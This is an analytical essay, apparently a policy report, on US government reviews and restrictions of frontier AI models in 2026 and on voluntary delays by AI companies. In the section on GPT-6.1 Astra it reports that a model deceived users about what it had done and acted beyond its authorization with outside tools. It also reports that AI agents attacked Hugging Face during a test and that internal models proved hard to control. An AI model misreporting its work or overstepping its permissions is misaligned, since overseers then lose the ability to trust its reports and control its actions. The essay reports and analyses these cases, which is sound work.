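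It is less certain that the change came in those last 12 days. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the draft Trump rejected, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical. Both could be fair if negotiators had already cut the window before 21 May and the later edits were small, or if the window was almost the only thing that changed. In either case, people who feared delay had real influence over the text, which complicates the claim that safety advocates simply got the restrictions they asked for.

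### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off its models, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In late June, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The earlier June directive applied to models that had already been released.

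OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

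Axios' source said that officials sought a limited release of GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with Anthropic's model. The source denied that the administration was suddenly becoming stricter. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report, however, that OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, below "Cyber Critical", the most dangerous level on the scale for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

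The preview started on Friday 26 June. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners would get access, including through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

OpenAI gave different impressions of who chose the customers. Altman told his staff that the government was approving each one. The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Its public announcement mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only kept officials informed. Altman's account to his staff is probably the most accurate. He repeated the point on X, writing that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as teiss reported. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, also reported that the government had approved the roughly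 20 names individually.

OpenAI argued in the same announcement that this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners who needed them. The company had accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a broad release.

### Clearance and the length of the delay

During the preview, CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI could go ahead with the launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI announced that night that all three models would launch on Thursday 9 July, and they did.

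The public therefore waited 13 days longer than the first partners for GPT-5.6, whereas it went without Fable 5 for about 19 days. The government may have caused less than 13 days of delay. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI had already used 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to attack its own system, and planned two more weeks of testing by humans before launch. If OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, the request barely delayed the public release. But the company made clear it would have preferred a different kind of release, so it might well have launched on 26 June and continued testing afterwards. The 13 days also exclude any time OpenAI spent waiting for officials before the preview began, for which neither side has given a figure.

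By Altman's account, the time was useful. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he described "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He did not detail the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether they made the model much safer. According to Fortune (2026), he thought government testing was good as long as the process was understandable, fair and quick. On CNBC he gave a commercial reason for wanting it, arguing that a company seeking broad access for a powerful model has to be confident in its safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*).

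Altman had reasons to be polite, since he was launching a product that officials had held back until that week and would need their goodwill for the next one. But his praise is consistent with what he wrote in June, when he also accepted testing. His complaint then was that the government was choosing customers, which it stopped doing when the preview ended.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

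A White House official disputed that there had been any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the no-licensing clause in the June order. This was formally correct, since no published order compelled OpenAI to do anything, and OpenAI described its part as voluntary.

Few outside the administration found this convincing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* argued that the case showed the review was not really voluntary. Tech Brew wrote that labs were being "voluntold" what to do and that Meta had also faced pressure to submit its models. Tom's Hardware reported a source's claim that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval, a warning that, if the claim is accurate, came close to a threat.

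OpenAI also had the example of Fable 5, which officials had forced offline less than two weeks earlier. Altman could see the risk of refusing even without a threat. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, since it had been sharing information about GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's suspension. Because it chose not to refuse, we don't know what the consequences of refusing would have been.

Several critics said the result amounted to licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime that had existed since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. The R Street Institute had welcomed Vance's speech in 2025. Its Adam Thierer predicted in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry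 concerns* (2026) that Trump's team would produce "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had.

In the GPT-5.6 case, officials were able to postpone a general release for about two weeks and select the customers in the meantime, with the company's reluctant consent. This did not establish that they could refuse permission permanently, as a licensing authority could. That difference may matter less than it seems to a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks. Critics objected mainly to the process, which gave companies no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal an unfavorable decision, whether or not officials had good reasons to be careful.

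### The August framework

More rules were due by 1 August, 60 days after the order. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not tell Axios what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Officials kept more secret than the order required. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. An official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

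Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered frontier model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks" were not clearly defined. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review. Companies would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

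During the 30-day review, the developer would also have to limit its own employees' access to the model. Unlike a postponed launch, this could interrupt work on the model's successor. How much would depend on how strict the limits are and whether staff can keep using the previous model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which would leave earlier development unaffected. But a problem found that late is more likely to delay the launch.

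The framework exempted open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the next day in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' sources added that it would not restrict open models after release either. The exemption spares developers who could hardly comply with a customer-by-customer release, since anyone can download their models. But it is odd from a security standpoint, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so any check has to come before then. If an open model reached Mythos's level at hacking, the framework as reported would allow its release without review.

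Most of the criticism was about secrecy. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor reported that some people in the industry worried that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

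Smaller laboratories complained that the secret review framework could put them at a competitive disadvantage. Nolan (2026), in a Fortune newsletter on their objections, relayed critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same argument in September, when a coalition from both left and right was asking for the framework to be published. A company that hasn't read the rules can't plan its testing and launch date around them, and may lose weeks finding out what they require. Critics accuse safety advocates of regulatory capture on similar grounds, but here the advantage would come from officials' decision to withhold an unclassified document, and publishing it would remove most of the problem. It is also unclear how many small companies would have been affected, because Axios'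 sources expected the framework to leave out many of those with less advanced systems.

Other critics wanted a more independent review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, so it could lengthen the delays that critics of caution complain about.

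### Reviews of later models

Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. Forlini does not say how long the government had the model. There was no public dispute like the one over GPT-5.6, perhaps because review had become routine or because officials were less worried about this model.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Trump had created a "super intelligence" task force. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Developers therefore had to plan around an unpublished process while the officials in charge of it disagreed.

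The June order does not require the government to announce which models it has reviewed or how long each review took. It remains unclear whether officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 under the framework, or how long any review lasted. Anthropic promised expanded early access in July, so some form of review of Fable 5.2 would be unsurprising, but that promise is weak evidence of what happened months later. A model's release also does not show whether it was reviewed or for how long.

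This limits what anyone can conclude about delay. The well-documented cases, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, are also the ones that caused public arguments, and both predate the framework. The public record would look the same whether later reviews ran alongside the companies' own testing without delaying users' access or companies postponed launches without saying so.

### The cryptography findings

In December the government's requests extended to research that had not led to any release. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before telling the public.

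The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards for encryption designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Both companies still now plan to switch to those standards themselves sooner than before, in the first half of 2027.

Governments took the findings seriously. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial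 Times report that the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

The NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported this in early December, and Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

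Such a request differs from the ones in June, when officials wanted to control who could use a finished model and any effect on progress would be indirect. A research pause stops the work itself, but it is much narrower than a pause in training because the companies could keep building more capable models without using them in one branch of mathematics. The June order offers little guidance on requests for a research pause. Its review covers access to models before they go to partners, and its no-licensing clause applies only to mandatory requirements.

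The sequence also fits the critics' first link better than the earlier cases do. The companies told the government about a danger, and the government asked them to stop the work that had revealed it. But they reported a specific result that British officials confirmed, and keeping quiet would have left governments less time to replace the affected algorithms.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Her argument is strongest if others are close to the same results, because a pause would then hold back the people most likely to warn governments and leave less scrupulous researchers free to continue. If Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead, a short pause could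 give network operators time to change their encryption before anyone else catches up. The two companies reached such results separately, which suggests that a third could follow, though few others can match their resources.

The companies wrote in their joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

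## Models that companies held back without a government order

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each withheld or postponed a model, and no known government order required them to. These cases can be roughly compared with the June interventions. If companies hold models back on their own, officials cannot have caused all the delay that followed safety warnings, and an order may sometimes have caused less delay than it appears to.

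The comparison is rough because none of the three companies could ignore the government. They had all seen officials force Fable 5 offline, and the August framework allowed officials to review a model without announcing it. A developer that postpones a launch voluntarily may still be guessing how officials would react.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had aimed to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

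Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest explanation in a Wall Street Journal interview with Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

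The model was also better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. That made the defects more serious, because a person who leaves an AI agent to work alone relies on its report of what it did.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers missed an upgrade but kept the models they already had. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI set no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra and turned to the safety of later models, which it expected to be more capable. By early December its strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, so users waited at most about two months past the planned launch for a successor.

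Officials probably had little to do with this decision. Zeff attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised during internal testing, and the June executive order's benchmarks cover hacking ability, not honesty or obedience.

It is harder to tell how much safety advocacy influenced the decision. A company with no interest in AI risk might also have withheld an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, simply because it is a bad product. But Zeff says major developers rarely abandon a release over safety, which suggests that ordinary quality control had not usually led them to do so.

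### Google limits Gemini 4 Argon

Two days later, on 30 September, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that only a limited group would get access. Anthropic had used a similar staged release for Mythos Preview in April. Google had made a Gemini 4 model publicly available by early December, but it is unclear whether it had lifted the restriction on Argon by then.

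A government role is harder to rule out for Google's Argon than in OpenAI's case. The June order envisages a first release to selected users for models with advanced hacking abilities. Google had already given officials early access to another model in July, and it announced the Argon restriction the day after AI leaders met President Trump at the White House. These facts don't show that officials asked for the restriction, but they make Argon the weakest of the three cases as evidence of what companies do without government involvement.

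### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without changing customers' access. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and the security of its weights. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). He would extend the delay if progress on safety was not good enough by January.

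Anthropic's delay was more precautionary than the Astra decision, because OpenAI had seen its model misbehave, while Anthropic was responding to harm that a model it had not yet trained might cause. The delay is also harder to judge, because nobody can compare the postponed model with the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and running the models, according to Rojas. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that they included several of the most senior leaders of capabilities work, and that dozens of others had moved in the preceding months. Moving so many people could slow work on later models too, even if pretraining starts in January as planned. The company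 had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic's separate pause in releasing new frontier models also delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with this pause. In the passage announcing the pause, Amodei did not name the models or give the length of the delays, so these delays cannot be added to the six weeks.

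Anthropic's shares, which had been listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay to close at $106.45, Ortutay reports. One day's trading in a newly listed company has many possible causes, but the rise does not support the idea that any voluntary delay will cost a company too much in the stock market.

The six-week training delay was more than twice as long as the 19 days Fable 5 was offline, and about three times as long as the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release. Delaying training has different consequences from losing a product, but the longest known delay of the year at a US developer was voluntary.

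### What Amodei asked for in September

The November decision followed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a proposal that Amodei had published on 12 September. He asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask them to stop training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

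Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

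Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when others proposed it. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant faults, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Critics of the 2023 letter often objected that nobody knew what to do with the time, and this work would be a use for it. On this view, a delay helps only if the developer does such work during it.

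The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

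Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Johnson reports that by November, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside the company. The second step needed the other companies' cooperation, and Amodei thought some forms of it also needed government help.

### Why a company would not slow down alone

Amodei bases his case for coordination on how close the competitors are. He wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead by about half, and a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese rival by 12 to 23 percent.

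A company that delays a release bears all the losses from the delay, but much of the safety benefit goes to other people. If its rivals keep going, the dangerous capabilities still arrive almost as soon, but from a less careful company. If all developers wait equally long, their order in the race does not change, so each may prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to go first.

A Lawfare article on coordinated pauses quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that others could verify. Verification matters because a company that secretly kept training could gain months on those that kept their word. That is one reason Amodei put embedded evaluators first.

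Another reason for Anthropic to avoid falling behind is its belief that it can improve the whole industry by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *Part 2*, he concedes that this approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still far from adequate. He points out that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

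Then in November Anthropic slowed down alone, by six weeks. The decision shows that some voluntary delays are possible despite competition, at least for a company near the front with money to spare. It is weaker evidence that companies would accept the year or two that Amodei thought valuable, because six weeks is only about an eighth of a year and he called even that "very substantial".

### The antitrust problem

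Companies that agree to slow down together face a legal risk that a company acting alone does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could look like an illegal restraint, whatever its purpose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they were clearly beneficial.

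Amodei wrote in an essay that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements, including the exchange about the waiver. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. They do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns.

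The suit faced a difficulty from the start because executives can publicly agree that slower progress would be good without promising one another anything, and joint work on safety is not necessarily a joint limit on speed. Even so, the case may make companies more cautious about talking to each other. The consumers who brought it treat slower AI progress as a harm in itself, as do critics of the safety movement.

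Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether an antitrust waiver is necessary. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

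The proposal *Coordinated Pausing*, which predates this dispute, describes four arrangements in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find them. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, they pause when a shared auditor finds a problem. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. Antitrust risk is greatest where competitors make promises to each other. A legal duty largely avoids this risk because companies have nothing to negotiate with their rivals, but it gives officials the power over development that many critics of the June interventions oppose.

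### Replies from Sacks and Trump

David Sacks, who had defended the June export controls, answered Amodei and Altman within a day or so. By then he chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He wrote that their companies were at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He objected to what they wanted in return, telling them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

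Sacks also opposed an approval process for new models. He argued that market pressure and product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause, already discipline developers. A developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, and it knows more about its own model than an official does. An approval process could weaken that incentive if a company could defend itself by citing the government's permission. Sacks objected in particular that the process the companies wanted would supersede liability.

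He thought the danger was exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). If he is right, liability may be enough, since the remaining harms would be small enough for courts to handle.

The argument is weaker for very large harms. Liability compensates people only after the damage is done, and only up to what the company can pay. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, the largest on record, and the attack Amodei feared could cost several times that. A company facing a loss larger than its assets has less reason to guard against the part of the loss it couldn't pay.

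Amodei replied to the liability argument in November, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He rejected the view that liability alone can ensure safety and asked for regulation "in addition to" it, but he also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. This answers Sacks's complaint about superseding liability, though the two men still disagree about whether anyone should check a model before it does harm. The European Union will provide some evidence about liability. From 9 December, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

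Companies that follow Sacks's advice on slowing down risk the kind of lawsuit that consumers filed five days after his reply if they "agree" with each other. If each company decides separately, they are within the law, but whoever waits still loses ground. Anthropic decided on its November delay separately, so the delay was close to what Sacks had recommended.

President Trump's administration moved towards parts of Amodei's plan without making them compulsory. According to Amodei, the voluntary White House accord of 29 September called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, a modest version of his third step. The timing does not show that either measure responded to his essay. The accord suggests that Trump preferred promises from companies to a legal limit on their speed.

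Other critics thought the president was leaving too much to the companies. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve that lead. The proposal could still be right, but the benefit to Anthropic is a good reason to want someone other than the leading companies to set the pace.

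### When the strongest models stay inside

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

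OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, it announced the training delay. No exact number was given for the "many" employees, and people who speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But neither company dismissed the concern in its reply, and both acknowledged that delays were possible.

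Keeping a model inside the company prevents some kinds of harm. Outsiders cannot access the model to jailbreak it, and the company can identify the staff who use it, record what they do and switch it off. If the main danger is that criminals would use the model to break into computers, internal use is much safer than a public launch.

Withholding a model does less to prevent harm when the model misbehaves on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, not while working for a customer. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to misreport its actions would mislead an OpenAI engineer as easily as a subscriber, and the engineer may be using the model on the company's most sensitive systems. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model, which is why Amodei listed the security of weights among his reasons for delay.

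Internal models can also speed up the development of their successors, the process that worried Amodei in September. Ortutay reports that METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. A rule that covers only public releases doesn't restrict this use and could even encourage it, since a company that can't sell a model has more computing power available to run it for research.

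Holding back a model gives the company power that outsiders cannot easily see. If only the developer has the best model, no one else can use it to find software flaws, plan a business or design the next model, and competitors, academics and governments must judge the state of AI from weaker public versions. Release spreads the benefits and exposes the model to independent testing. Limited release to selected partners reduces the imbalance, but the developer or an official still decides who gets the advantage. Altman made this complaint about GPT-5.6.

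Embedded evaluators are meant to give outsiders information about internal models without a release. How well this works depends on whether the evaluators are independent and can publish what they find. Sacks questioned METR's independence in his September reply. Evaluators also can't replace the thousands of outside users who find faults nobody thought to test for, although those users include the attackers the company wants to keep out.

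Anthropic has also tried restricting its own use of its models. It temporarily limited employees' access to one frontier model, and it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future ones. Constantin reports that Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and might lengthen it. The wait is short, but it applies to the use of AI that most directly speeds up AI development. Neither the June directive nor the request to OpenAI was designed to limit that use.

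## Did the warnings cause the intervention? The testimony compared

Sixty-six days after Anthropic warned the public about Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's newer models. Many commentators connected the two events. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) wrote that no company had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally", and called the result a crisis of Anthropic's own making. Stan's timeline begins on 27 January with a 19,000-word essay in which Amodei called AI a "serious civilisational challenge", and ends with the June shutdown.

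But the timeline also includes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its preparations to go public, which have little to do with safety warnings. Any of several events could have led to the order. The warning was necessary if officials would not have restricted the models without it, and sufficient if it would have caused the restriction by itself. It could also have been a contributing factor that made a restriction more likely, earlier or harsher.

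### How a warning could supply the grounds

Officials usually learn what an unreleased model can do from the company that built it. If the company calls the model too dangerous for the public and then releases a version with safeguards, a flaw in those safeguards means, by the company's own account, that the public may now have the dangerous model. An official who ignored the flaw and then saw a bank attacked would have no excuse, because the company had described the danger in writing. If the company had not described the danger, the same official would have found a restriction harder to justify.

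David Sacks made much the same argument in his defence of the order on 13 June, which Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that Anthropic had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked the government to regulate it, so the company was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small". He added that playing down the jailbreak did not fit Anthropic's brand as the AI safety company. Sacks was holding Anthropic to a stricter standard than its competitors because of its own statements about the model.

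Anthropic had also called for the kind of government power that officials later used. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 June that the company had published a policy framework calling for government authority to block risky models. The order came two days later. The NSA was reportedly pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the framework probably did not give officials the idea. But having published it, Anthropic could not object to the power in principle, so it objected to the process and the evidence.

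Some critics thought Anthropic had lost the right to complain. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) found it laughable that safety activists had wanted restrictions for years and then said "no! Not like that!" Evans was accusing them of inconsistency, which could be a fair charge even if the warnings had no effect on officials. Mowshowitz rejected the charge, writing that a person who complains that the house is too cold can still object when someone burns it down.

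In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson instead thought the conflict was inevitable because of what the models could do. If Mythos was not powerful enough to justify the order, he argued, the next model or the one after it would be. If he is right, silence would have delayed the conflict a little at most. He still sympathised with people who regard Anthropic's statements as scaremongering, and he asked why the company would fight a government "doing exactly what you claim to want".

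### The jailbreak and the model behind it

Amazon's report explains the date of the order better than the April warning does. The warning had been public for more than two months when the report reached senior officials, and the order followed about a day later. According to a passage that a reader quoted under the LessWrong copy of *The Once And Future Fable #2*, officials may have invited the report, though Fortune could not establish whether they had. If the White House was asking companies what they thought of the model, it was probably worried before Amazon called.

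Amazon's findings explain the reaction less well. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic chose her, so she was not a neutral reviewer. But Mowshowitz noted a few days after the order that nobody on the other side had explained what in the report was alarming.

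Officials had also tolerated other jailbreaks. Mowshowitz points out that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a substantial one, which Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's documentation. The government also did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5, which Anthropic's defenders say could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Amazon's finding was frightening only to someone who already believed that the underlying model was much more dangerous.

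Officials could have formed that belief from Anthropic's warning or from what they had seen themselves by June. In May, Platformer described the NSA using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, and that work could have convinced the agency that the model was dangerous without any warning from Anthropic. The White House was already opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, partly for security reasons and partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve government users too.

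Mowshowitz thought it crazy to treat the order as a response to Anthropic saying its models were dangerous, "rather than a response to the Anthropic models actually being dangerous". The two are hard to separate, because Anthropic's warning and briefings were a large part of why officials looked at the models. If the company had sold Mythos quietly in April, officials would probably have learned about its abilities later, from customers, competitors or an attack. By then many more people would have had the model, and officials might have acted more drastically.

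The administration's later behaviour also suggests that it worried more about hacking than about the wider dangers safety advocates feared. In September President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX" (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). A month earlier, his officials had finished a framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities.

### What happened to other models

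The comparison most favourable to the critics is with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI updated the model on 22 June, that it scored 85.6 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, and that it rivalled Mythos with much less fanfare and political pushback. If Anthropic's warning had caused the intervention, we would expect a model with similar abilities from a quieter company to avoid restriction, as this one did.

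However, OpenAI announced the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, who are presumably easier to supervise than the general public. That could explain why officials treated the update differently from Fable 5, but not why the order covered Mythos 5, which also had few users. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because it was the same underlying model as Fable 5, or because they no longer trusted Anthropic to choose who used it.

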